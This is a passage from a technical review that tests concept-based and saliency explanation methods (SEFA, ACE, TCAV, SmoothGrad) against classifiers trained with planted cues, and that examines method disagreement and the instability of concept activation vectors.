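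Water's V rose only from 0.60 in the original network to 0.70 after fine-tuning, though, and a white plate's rose from 0.31 to 0.35. Balayn and colleagues say the background concepts weren't relevant in the original network, but their table lists both of these for it. Only grass, trees and faces, which scored 0.58, 0.47 and 0.65 after fine-tuning, are missing from the original network's list.

It is also unclear whether the fine-tuned network relied on backgrounds at all. It scored 97.56%, compared with 88% for the original, but choosing among three classes instead of 1,000 could alone account for the improvement. The test images had the same backgrounds as the training images, so the network could have reached that score by recognising lobsters, plates, or both. To tell which, one would have to test it on images with different backgrounds, such as a lobster in the sea or a shark on a plate.

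This experiment does have one advantage over the stamps and the viewpoint test, which is that both networks were given the same kinds of photographs. A simple count of the photographs' contents would have given about the same result for both, so the change in SEFA's results probably came from the saliency maps, and therefore from the network. With 300 annotated images, the average error in V from sampling was below 0.05, so the new background features are unlikely to be due to chance. The fish network is therefore fairly good evidence that SEFA's output depends on the network, though poor evidence that SEFA finds the right cue.

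### Does fine-tuning make a network rely on a cue?

Training on a biased dataset doesn't guarantee that a network will focus on certain concepts, although Balayn and colleagues describe their datasets as forcing it to. The network can learn any cue that gives correct answers. The Waterbirds network learned both the bird and the background, and Hermann and Lampinen's network favoured colour over shape, though both were equally useful.

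A fine-tuned network can also keep biases from its pre-training. In *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman, Jain and colleagues found this even after removing the bias from the fine-tuning dataset. The fish network had learned to recognize lobsters, sharks and tench from ImageNet before fine-tuning, so it had little need to learn a new cue. Any use it made of backgrounds may also have come from ImageNet.

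The gender networks, by contrast, had a lot to gain from the stamps, because the ordinary classifier was 76% accurate and the stamps were small, regular and easy to detect. This makes the stamp experiments the most convincing of the six, but it also limits what we can infer from them about the ordinary classifier, whose cues are presumably weaker, overlap with one another and are spread over more of the image. A method that finds a cue that adds 22 percentage points to accuracy could still miss one that adds two.

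### The annotators and the maps

The people who described the maps knew what to look for. Soilis and the PhD candidate who supervised him did all the annotation for the thesis, one person per task, after agreeing on which features to record and what to call them. Soilis acknowledges that using a single annotator per task introduces bias, but argues that several would have used inconsistent words. The bias hardly matters for a bright yellow date, which almost anyone would describe as yellow. It matters more for the viewpoint and fish networks, where the annotator has to decide whether a faint patch of colour covers the cheek, the neck or the background.

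Balayn and colleagues later gave the maps from the fine-tuned fish network to Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who had not designed the test. Three workers described each set of ten images. Their descriptions also pointed to water for sharks; grass, trees and human body parts for tench; and plates for lobsters. This suggests that the backgrounds were visible in the highlighted areas.

The workers and the trained annotators agreed less closely on details. At the finest level of description, only 48% of the concepts from the workers' annotations matched those of the trained annotators, and the workers recovered 61% of the trained annotators' concepts. Balayn and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to vocabulary, as when workers wrote "oyster" or "shrimp" instead of "shellfish". But even for the concepts that matched, the values of V differed by 0.18 on average, which is more than the increase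 for water after fine-tuning.

The choice of saliency method also makes the stamp results look better. SEFA's maps come from SmoothGrad, which averages the sensitivity of the prediction over several noisy copies of an image. Soilis chose it after comparing three methods on networks with planted cues, again using Inception-V3 and the gender photographs. For one network he put a square in the corner of every woman's photograph, and for another he put a line across the top. For the third he turned the women's photographs to greyscale and left the men's in colour. All three networks were more than 99.84% accurate. Every method marked the cues to some extent, but SmoothGrad's maps were cleaner than those from one of the other methods and distinguished more finely between pixels than those from the other.

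Choosing a method this way is sensible, but it means the stamp experiments did not test the maps independently. SmoothGrad had already done well on small marks in the same photographs, so it was likely to succeed with dates and times. It might do less well on networks without planted cues.

A SEFA explanation of the greyscale network would have been especially interesting, because that network almost certainly relied on the absence of colour, and ACE's explanation of the ordinary gender classifier consisted mostly of grey and white surfaces. Soilis reports that the maps highlighted black, grey and white pixels, but he didn't annotate them, so we don't know whether SEFA's explanation would have been "grey" or a list of shirts and pavements.

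### ACE on the same networks

The thesis compares SEFA with ACE on the original classifiers but doesn't apply ACE to any of the six networks above. Balayn and colleagues did run ACE on the viewpoint and fish networks, and on a network fine-tuned to tell ambulances from moving vans.

For women seen from behind, ACE's leading concept was "dark grey hair or shirt", with TCAV scores of 0.97 to 1. For men seen from the front, it returned grey, white or grey shirts, and grey pavement or shirts, followed by light brown skin at 0.6 to 0.8. Hair and skin reflect the viewpoint, so ACE found part of the cue, although it was unclear whether some of its image patches showed hair at all. For the fish network, Balayn and colleagues list only "white or light grey" and "white or beige". The white might come from plates, but a user who didn't already suspect plates would learn very little from this.

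They had filtered these results to keep only clusters in which they could recognise the same thing in at least five of ten patches, so ACE may have found more than the table suggests. They also judged ACE against backgrounds that the fish network may not have used, so a poor result there is only weak evidence against ACE.

The stamp networks would have been a fairer test, but the paper gives only SECA's results for them. ACE might do well on the colour network, since it can cluster patches such as yellow text. Like SEFA, it should have trouble with women in the time network because no photograph of a woman contained a time. ACE could find the time only when explaining the male class.

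The published data don't include the missing comparison. Soilis (2020), in *Gender classification of PA-100K dataset, a Pedestrian Attribute dataset*, released the gender photographs at 75 by 75 pixels on 4TU.ResearchData, a Dutch repository, but the description there doesn't mention stamps. Balayn (2023), in *Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models*, added a larger archive with one set of vehicles, one of pedestrians and four of fish, selected to contain different biases. It includes saliency maps for one model and the annotators' descriptions, but its listing doesn't mention stamped photographs or output from ACE. The paper's companion page (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021, *The Web Conference (WWW) 2021*) links to the code and result files and says the data are available on request. To run ACE on a stamp network, a researcher could add new stamps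 to the released photographs and repeat the fine-tuning.

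## How have other concept methods done when the cue was known?

ACE uses TCAV to compute its importance scores, and several groups have tested TCAV on networks with planted cues. The scores usually showed which of two known cues mattered more to a network. But they were a poor measure of how much a cue mattered, and they did not reveal cues that nobody had thought to test.

### Captions that may be wrong

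Kim and colleagues ran the first of these tests themselves. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the right class. In each of the others, they replaced a different share of the captions with random words, such as "rabbit". They trained one network on each of the four versions.

Kim et al. tested each network on photographs without captions and concluded that it had used the picture if accuracy stayed high. They also computed TCAV scores for the pictures and the captions. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and the picture's TCAV score was high in each. For cucumbers, some networks depended more on the caption. As the captions became less reliable, accuracy without them rose, and so did the picture's score.

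This is a good result for TCAV, although Kim and colleagues give no figure for how closely the scores matched the accuracy. Their standard is also incomplete, because high accuracy without captions shows only that the network could classify from the picture alone. The same network might still have followed a caption that said "zebra" on a photograph of a cab.

Saliency maps of the same networks did badly, which matters for SEFA because one of the two methods tested was SmoothGrad. Fifty online workers used the maps to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. Each worker saw only four images per task, whereas SEFA pools descriptions of hundreds of images. Pooling reduces random errors, but it wouldn't help if the maps regularly marked a caption that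 the network ignored.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) compared two networks trained on the same images. Yang and Kim cut out objects such as dogs and backpacks and pasted them onto photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object appeared equally often in every scene, so the objects carried no information about the scenes. One network learned to name the object, and the other learned to name the scene. When Yang and Kim removed the objects, the first network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the second's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%.

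A good explanation should therefore score the objects higher for the first network than for the second. TCAV showed the largest difference of the methods tested, just ahead of GradCAM, a saliency method that works from a late layer.

Yang and Kim then trained ten scene networks. The first network's training images had a dog in every image of one scene class, the second's had a dog in two classes, and so on up to all ten, where the dog was useless as a clue. They removed the dog from pictures of bamboo forests and recorded how much accuracy each network lost. TCAV's scores followed these losses more closely than any saliency method's did. However, the losses were between 14 and 21 percentage points when the dog appeared in six classes or fewer, and practically zero when it appeared in seven or more. A score could follow them fairly well just by telling these two groups apart.

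TCAV also had unusually clean image sets here. Its concept examples were 100 scenes with a dog and its comparison images were 100 scenes without one, so the two sets differed in little except the dog. Such sets may be hard to find for "long hair" in street photographs.

Yang and Kim also tested how saliency methods treat an object that is visible but irrelevant. They added dog pixels to a scene and adjusted them until the network's outputs were almost the same as without the dog. With most methods other than plain gradients and GradCAM, the attribution of that area still changed by more than 10% in over 80% of the images. If a saliency map marks the dog, an annotator who describes the map will write "dog", even though the dog barely affected the outputs.

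### The score and the size of the effect

Both tests asked only for the right order. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, compared TCAV scores with measured effects. They define the effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ as

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

Here $do(C=1)$ means adding the concept to the images and changing nothing else, and $do(C=0)$ means removing it. The difference is the average change in the output, which is close to reliance as defined earlier. For a two-class classifier, it ranges from −1 to 1.

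Their simplest images show a single red or green bar, which the network has to classify as horizontal or vertical. They can vary how often the colour matches the class. Recolouring a bar changes nothing else, so the measured effect is exact. They did the same with an object pasted onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. For portraits, they measured the effect of blonde hair on a gender classifier by editing hair colour with StarGAN, an image generator. That measurement is approximate because the generator may have changed other things too.

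The table compares the measured effect with TCAV and with a simple association, which is the average output for images with the concept minus the average for images without it.

| Concept and classes | Share of each class with the concept | Measured effect | Association | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, horizontal or vertical bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red, horizontal or vertical bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
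| Object, bathroom or shower | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Object, bathroom or shower | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Object, bathroom or shower | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Blonde hair, women or men | 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Blonde hair, women or men | 99% and 50% | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Blonde hair, women or men | 95% and 5% | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Blonde hair, women or men | 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

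In these rows, TCAV ranks the networks within each group correctly. But when the effect of blonde hair more than doubles, from 0.18 to 0.47, the TCAV score rises only from 0.95 to 0.98, as expected from a score that counts signs rather than sizes.

The comparison is a little unfair to TCAV because random concepts score about 0.5, not 0. *Explaining Explainability* (2024), which gives recommendations for using CAVs, reports this baseline. The error in the first row is therefore roughly 0.26 rather than 0.76, but the score is still clearly above neutral for a colour the network ignored. For another network, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. Recolouring the bars again had no effect, yet the colour got a TCAV score of 1.0.

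Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class caused TCAV's error. If the examples of red bars came from the same biased collection, most of them were also horizontal, and the CAV would have reflected both colour and orientation. Balanced examples might then have prevented much of the error.

The association column matters for SEFA because the difference it reports would equal Cramér's V, the statistic SEFA uses, if the classifier gave yes-or-no predictions, half the images had the concept, and half got each prediction. This difference was too high in every row. SEFA's V could be closer to the truth because it counts only what annotators see in highlighted areas, but that depends entirely on the saliency maps.

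Goyal and colleagues also propose estimating the effect with a generator they train on the classifier's images, with labels for the concept and the class. One version draws new pairs of images that differ only in the concept. Its estimate for the last bathroom row was 0.65, compared with the measured 0.69. A second version encodes a real image and redraws it with the concept changed, and its estimate was only 0.35. For blonde hair, the two versions gave similar results. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking any such generator with a label assigned to images at random, which should have no effect. On coloured digits, their estimate for a random label was 0.003.

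They chose bathrooms and showers because those two scenes were hard for networks to tell apart. With easier pairs, the networks did not use the pasted object, so its effect was zero. Soilis's fish network also had an easy task, so it may not have used the plates or the water either.

### Removing every other clue

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a way to make sure that a network uses the planted cue. They reassign the labels of the training and test images at random, keeping each label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. They then change the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image now labelled positive. A network that ignores the watermark can expect an accuracy of at most

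$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

so a network that clearly exceeds $p^*$ must be using it. At $r = 0.5$, nothing in the original photographs predicts the label. On 200 test images, a network that ignored the watermark would then have only about a 0.3% chance of getting 60% or more right.

Without this step, even a perfect match between cue and label is little evidence that a network relies on the cue. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. The network was accurate with the animal alone, with the background alone and with both, so an explanation that named the animal would not have been wrong. They make the same objection to Yang and Kim's use of a dog to mark certain scenes, but it is weaker there because Yang and Kim measured how much accuracy each network lost without the dog.

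They trained 100 networks on images of similar bird species with random labels. The planted cue was a watermark, blur, noise, a change of brightness or a shift in hue. Seventy of the networks were more than 95% accurate, so nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the part of the image that carried the cue. They tested five saliency methods, including SmoothGrad, and none consistently came close to that. The best, SHAP, placed 69% of its attribution in areas that covered 40% of the image on average, where a random map would have placed 40%. For most combinations of method and cue, the share also did not rise steadily as training made the networks more accurate, even though a more accurate network had to be using the cue more.

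This standard is strict for SEFA's purposes, because SmoothGrad gives almost every pixel some sensitivity, while an annotator only has to see the cue among the brightest areas. The maps also often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, which matters more for SEFA. Zhou and colleagues think the network detects the watermark and defaults to the other answer when it detects none. Soilis suspected the same of his time network. Zhou and colleagues also credit a map for marking the empty place where a watermark would have been, but SEFA's annotators would have nothing to describe there.

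*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, for a family of attribution methods that includes SHAP, the output may be sensitive to a feature even if its attribution is zero, so a blank area on an attribution map doesn't prove that the area is irrelevant.

### A cue that the user does not suspect

In these experiments, the researchers knew which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or photographs of dogs.

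They first checked whether each network relied on a cue. They added the cue to images that lacked it and that the network assigned to other classes, then counted how many predictions switched to the cue's class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and every class.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the tester included them in the list of concepts, but it did not detect the blur even when the blur was listed. When the list contained only other concepts, such as clinical signs in the X-rays, a statistical test found no difference between the scores for the spurious networks and those for the normal ones. The test can easily miss a difference if the list is short, but a person reading the scores would probably not have noticed one either. TCAV did not report reliance on the tag in networks that did not use it.

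SmoothGrad was much worse in this last respect. The table shows how closely its maps matched an ideal map that marked only the tag. The measure is 1 for identical maps and close to zero for unrelated ones. All the test images carried a tag.

| Network | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Ignores the tag | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

For the knee X-rays and the dogs, the maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network did not use it as when it did. This strengthens the suspicion that SEFA's high values for the stamps came largely from the photographs. But the measure compares whole maps, so an annotator who looks only at the brightest areas might still see a difference.

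Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One group knew about the possible cues and the other did not. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Spurious network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, told |
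|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the cues and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had not been told about the cues. This is a little harsh, since the median fell from 4 for the normal network to 3 for the spurious one with TCAV or SmoothGrad, but stayed at 4 without an explanation. The explanations seem to have made people more hesitant, but hesitant users may still deploy the classifier.

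*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that applies to all kinds of explanation and argues, more optimistically, that some of them may reveal unknown cues.

### Confirming a cue and discovering one

TCAV can confirm a suspicion because the tester supplies the concept. Suppose a network relies on a hospital tag, and a tester tries ten clinical concepts whose CAVs are perpendicular to the tag's direction. The derivative along each CAV doesn't measure the network's response to the tag, however strong it is. More clinical concepts don't help unless one of the new CAVs happens to have a component along the tag's direction.

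A saliency map doesn't use such a list, but it needs an image that contains the cue to reveal it. Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps for images without the tag and found little sign that the network relied on it. A tester who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to choose images that have one.

SEFA and ACE were designed to work without a list of suspected cues, so TCAV's failure on unknown cues doesn't necessarily apply to them. SEFA lets annotators write down whatever the maps highlight, but they can record a cue only if it appears in the sample, they notice it, and they have a word for it. A date is easy to name, but few people shown a highlighted patch of blurred background would write "blurred" rather than "grass".

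Rare cues are also a problem for SEFA. If a cue appears in only one of two equally common classes, at least 7.7% of the images in that class must contain it for its V to reach Soilis's cut-off of 0.2. This is true even if the network follows the cue every time and the annotators never miss it.

ACE finds its own concepts, so a visible tag that occurs in most images of a class should produce a cluster. That cluster's TCAV score would probably be high, as in the tests where the tag was on the list. Blur would be much harder to identify, because it affects many segments without being an object, and ACE enlarges small segments so much that they all look blurred to a person. People would probably name a cluster of blurred grass "grass", even if it scored high.

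These are predictions, because the planted-cue studies by Kim, Yang, Goyal, Adebayo and their colleagues did not run ACE. They ran TCAV with concepts the researchers had chosen, so they tested ACE's scores but not its search.

### Text classifiers with known effects

The most detailed recent comparison uses text, where it is easier than in images to change one concept and rewrite the rest. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built three sets of artificial texts: interviews with nurses about violence at work, forum posts by people describing symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. They started from equations that describe how concepts such as age, education and work experience affect one another. The language model GPT-4o then wrote each text from the resulting values, a template and some personal details.

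To measure an effect, they change one concept, recompute the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and details. They judge explanations against the difference between a classifier's outputs for the two texts. They also check whether an explanation puts pairs of changes in the right order. A perfect score on this check is 1, and random answers would score about 0.5.

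Matching, a simple method, did best. To estimate the effect of changing a concept in a text, it looks for a similar text that already has the new value and compares the classifier's outputs for the two. It scored 0.74 on average when a network fine-tuned for the same task judged the similarity. LEACE, which erases a concept from a network's activations, scored only 0.46 on the forum posts, the one dataset where Toker and colleagues could apply it, compared with 0.75 for matching. Removing a direction inside a network therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, even with labels for the concept.

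Toker and colleagues did not include ACE in their comparison. The method closest to ACE's scoring was a combination of TCAV and ConceptSHAP. They list its top three concepts for two examples, and in each, only one was among the three that mattered most. Picking three of the eight concepts at random would do about as well. No method found all three of the most important concepts in every case.

An earlier benchmark, CEBaB (2022), used restaurant reviews that people had edited to change one of four concepts, such as the quality of the food. According to Toker and colleagues, many popular methods did no better on it than a simple form of matching. On CEBaB, letting a language model write the edited reviews worked better than matching, but it worked worse on the new texts. Toker and colleagues think language models are good at imitating human edits, which CEBaB rewards. A ranking of methods may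 therefore depend on who made the reference edits.

A concept can also affect a classifier's output without the classifier relying on it directly. In the job applications, gender influences education and work experience, so changing gender changes those too. A classifier that used only the education section would still show an effect of gender, and an explanation that correctly showed it did not use gender would score lower.

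These data also show that knowing how the training examples were made isn't enough to tell how strongly a model relies on a concept. According to the equations used to make the examples, changing a nurse's age should shift the predicted risk of violence by 1.15. In three models that Toker and colleagues fine-tuned on the texts, the shift ranged from 0.51 to 1.05.

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, tested concept methods on text classifiers without a planted cue. They deleted concepts from the activations and recorded the change over all texts and over only the texts where the concept was active. Reporting both figures would be useful for images too. If a cue appears in 1% of images, removing it can change at most 1% of all predictions, even if the network relies on the cue whenever it is present.

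### Are planted cues too easy?

The usual objection to these tests is that a tag or a pasted dog is much simpler than the cues in ordinary photographs. Yang and Kim accept that a method that does well on their images may fail on natural ones. They argue that failure is more informative than success, because a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones.

The argument is sound if the planted cue is easier than natural cues in every way that affects the method. That holds for the bars, where there were only two concepts and nothing hid either of them, yet TCAV gave a high score to a colour that had no effect. It is less clear for blur, which may be harder to detect than many natural cues, so a method could fail on blur and still find long hair. Some failures also depend on how success is defined, such as requiring nearly all of a saliency map's attribution to fall on the cue.

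A method's success is hardest to generalise when the planted cue is strong. In Goyal and colleagues' table, TCAV gave scores near 1 to concepts with large effects, but it also gave scores above 0.7 to some concepts with weak effects. Testing only the strong concepts would have missed this problem. Soilis's stamps were all very strong cues, so a test of SEFA or ACE would reveal more if it used a series of networks in which the same cue ranged from useless to decisive.

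More realistic images would help too. FunnyBirds (2023) contains computer-generated birds whose species differ in their parts. Researchers can generate a bird without its beak or wing, which leaves no gap in the image to fill, and the network has to recognise the parts themselves rather than a mark added afterwards. The birds are still much simpler than photographs of pedestrians. Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to add realistic features to photographs, which would come closer to natural cues. But they can guarantee that the network uses the cue only if they know exactly which part of the image changed, and that is hard to ensure with a generator.

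## Are agreement and repeatability evidence of faithfulness?

A planted cue provides a known answer to check an explanation against, but only for the network trained on that cue. With an ordinary classifier, people often look for reassurance by checking whether a second method gives the same explanation, or whether one method gives it repeatedly.

### How much a second method adds

On photographs of ambulances and moving vans, both SEFA and ACE linked orange to ambulances and the dark underside of the vehicle to vans. Soilis treated such overlaps as evidence. The argument for doing so is that two methods are unlikely to make the same mistake, which holds only if their errors are independent.

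Suppose each method flags 80% of the cues that a classifier uses and 30% of the cues that it doesn't use. Suppose also that a cue has even odds of being used before we see any results. After one flag, the probability that the classifier uses the cue is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. If the errors are independent, a second flag raises it to

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.73} \approx 88\%$$

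If the two methods always make the same errors, the second flag was certain to follow the first, and the probability stays at 73%.

| Errors of the two methods | Both flag a used cue | Both flag an unused cue | Probability of use after two flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 9% | 88% |
| Halfway between | 72% | 19.5% | 79% |
| Fully shared | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Independent misses, shared false alarms | 64% | 30% | 68% |

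In the last row, two flags are weaker evidence than one. This could happen if both methods respond to association but miss cues for different reasons.

Assuming even odds that the classifier uses a cue is also generous. If it uses only one candidate cue in ten, a cue flagged twice has a 44% chance of being used when the errors are independent and a 23% chance when they are shared.

Very frequent agreement should make us suspect that the methods share errors. If their errors were independent, methods with these error rates would agree on only 63% of cues. To agree on 95%, they would have to make most of their errors on the same cues.

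### What SEFA and ACE share

We don't know the error rates of SEFA or ACE, but the two methods share several sources of error. Both use gradients, which describe only the effect of a small change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an S-shaped function that has levelled off at the input, where the gradient is almost zero even though the feature matters. Both methods could miss a cue for this reason.

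Both methods also explain the same network using photographs from the same collection. If grey pavement appears with long hair in those photographs, both methods are exposed to that correlation. Orange stripes are common on ambulances whether or not the network uses them, so a method that merely described the photographs would find them too.

A person then names the results. ACE returns unlabelled groups of image patches, and Soilis named a group after an object if that object appeared in at least three of ten patches. For both methods, he merged light and dark shades of a colour, which makes agreement more likely. Someone who has already seen orange stripes in SEFA's maps may also find them more easily in ACE's patches.

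The two methods still differ in how they find and score concepts, so they probably don't share all their errors. A fair estimate for a cue that both return would lie between the extremes in the table.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods that score the features of a single input. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off, and the other four, including SmoothGrad, use gradients.

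On photographs classified by a ResNet-18, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top regions. But the rank correlation across pixels between the gradient methods SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients was 0.001. Rank correlation is a strict measure, since two maps can mark the same object and still order its pixels differently. For a text classifier, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

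Krishna and colleagues found that, on criminal records with seven features, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad but disagreed with Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad is an average of gradients, so its agreement with plain gradients is weak evidence that either is right. They compared the top five features, and two random rankings would share 71% of those on average, so the amount of overlap should be judged against that baseline.

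They also showed 25 people pairs of explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7% for a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or recency, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition, which is a judgment of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven had personal rules for choosing a method, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity.

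Another response, taken in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to treat the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something a developer can control during training. A network trained for agreement might be easier to explain, or the methods might make more similar mistakes on it, and we couldn't tell which from their agreement.

### Different targets, different concepts

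Explanations can disagree even when they use the same network, photographs and labels. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes, using two trained linear steps. The first predicts concepts from the network's activations, and the second predicts the network's output from at most 32 of those concepts. The paper varies whether the second step predicts the scores for all classes or only the predicted class. It also varies whether the concepts are expressed as unrestricted numbers, as probabilities, or as present or absent.

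With present-or-absent concepts, the top three for "bedroom" were bed, building and pillow when the explanation had to match all the scores, but cap, buffet and saucepan when it had to match only the predicted class. The ranking ignores signs, so it includes some concepts that count against the class, such as "building". Across the six combinations, the top ten concepts of two explanations had a median of only one or two in common.

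The set-up explains part of this disagreement. Ramaswamy and colleagues removed correlated concepts separately for each form, so a concept available to one explanation was sometimes unavailable to another. But the two bedroom explanations had the same concepts available and still shared none of their top ones.

They also compared their results with earlier methods. When they set up their method to resemble NetDissect, which names individual neurons, the two gave the same top concept for eight of the ten neurons that NetDissect had matched most closely to a concept. But another earlier method doesn't allow negative weights, and adding or removing that restriction alone generally produced sets with no overlap. Agreement therefore depended heavily on how similar the calculations were.

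Disagreement between SEFA and ACE doesn't prove that either is wrong, because SEFA looks for features that distinguish the predicted classes, while ACE looks for changes that raise one class's score.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that more understandable explanations are less faithful. Their evidence is the average distance between the explanation's output and the network's. For indoor and outdoor scenes, with all scores as the target, the distance was 0.93 with unrestricted numbers and 4.20 with present-or-absent concepts. The gaps were similar with more classes. The trade-off is real between these extremes, but it is not steady. Probabilities, which they consider intermediate in understandability, did worst on the two-class task, at 6.79.

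SEFA's features are also either present or absent. In *UFO*, explanations that used present-or-absent concepts favoured those that were large, common and easy to read from the activations. Two methods that use such concepts could agree on large, common things only because they share this bias.

### Measures of faithfulness disagree too

Scoring two conflicting explanations for faithfulness may not settle the disagreement, because different measures can favour different explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves this for three common measures, sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. For each pair of measures, it constructs two explanations that the measures rank in opposite orders. Sufficiency tests how much of the output remains when one keeps only the top features, and comprehensiveness tests how far the output falls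 when one removes them. Infidelity compares the importance values with the measured effects of changes.

A made-up classifier shows how this can happen. Its "female" logit starts at 0, rises by 4 if a photograph has long hair, a grey background or both, and rises by 3 if it has a bag. A photograph with all three has a logit of 7.

| Features named | Logit with only these kept | Logit with these removed |
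|---|---|---|
| Long hair and bag | 7 | 4 |
| Long hair and grey background | 4 | 3 |

The first explanation scores better on sufficiency because it preserves the whole logit. The second scores better on comprehensiveness because removing its features lowers the logit more. If infidelity is measured by changing one feature at a time, the best-scoring explanation gives the bag an importance of 3 and the other two features zero, since either can replace the other, even though the classifier relies on all three.

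Measures also rank explanation methods differently in practice. *DocXEval* (2026) compared these rankings for models that read documents. Some rankings were moderately correlated, between 0.5 and 0.65, but those from two measures showed no correlation with the others. Tomsett and colleagues had already found weak correlations, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises their finding that the top method on one measure often came last on another.

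Using several measures helps only if they work in different ways. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that measures with similar mechanisms tend to rank methods alike, so a method that wins three deletion tests may have benefited from the same flaw in each. These studies scored the features of single inputs, but rankings of concept methods also depend on the measure. CRAFT beat ICE in deletion tests but had the larger error in a surrogate test.

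### Repeating the analysis

Each new set of random images gives TCAV a slightly different CAV. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. Its experiments on images, text and tables support this. When Soilis ran ACE on the gender classifier, he used 20 sets of 50 random photographs. With 500 in each set, the variance from this source would probably have been about a tenth as large, and the typical deviation about a third as large.

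The TCAV score can keep varying even as the CAV stabilizes, because it counts only whether each derivative is positive. Suppose the true derivative for a photograph is 0.01, and estimates that each use 100 random images vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 54% of the estimates are positive. With 10,000 random images per estimate, the standard deviation falls to 0.01 and the share rises to 84%. But if the true derivative is exactly zero, half the estimates are positive however many images we use. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that someone could get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and draw opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters.

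Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the count with a gradual score. With $S(x)$ for the derivative on image $x$, they average

$$\Phi(\alpha\, S(x))$$

over the class's images. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The number $\alpha$ sets how steep the rise is. A derivative that wavers around zero now contributes about 0.5 each time instead of jumping between 0 and 1.

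This can also help the scores reflect the size of effects. In the earlier example with three concepts, the ordinary TCAV scores were 1.00 for A, whose effect was tiny, 1.00 for B and 0.49 for C. With $\alpha = 10$, they become 0.51, 1.00 and 0.72, which rank the concepts in the same order as their average derivatives. But the result depends on $\alpha$. One of the settings that Schnoor and colleagues recommend turns each image's contribution into the probability that its true derivative is positive, so a tiny positive effect would again score close to 1 if the estimate were precise enough.

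They also question the usual practice of dividing the random images among many CAVs and averaging the scores, because each CAV is then computed from fewer images. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that computing CAVs with FastCAV gives more stable vectors than using the usual linear classifier.

Changing the layer can reverse a result even when the sampling error is small. *Explaining Explainability* includes a test on Elements, a set of generated images of coloured, textured shapes. For one class, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although a linear classifier could detect crosses with over 93% accuracy in both. To measure how common this is, the paper uses the formula

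$$|2(p - 0.5)|$$

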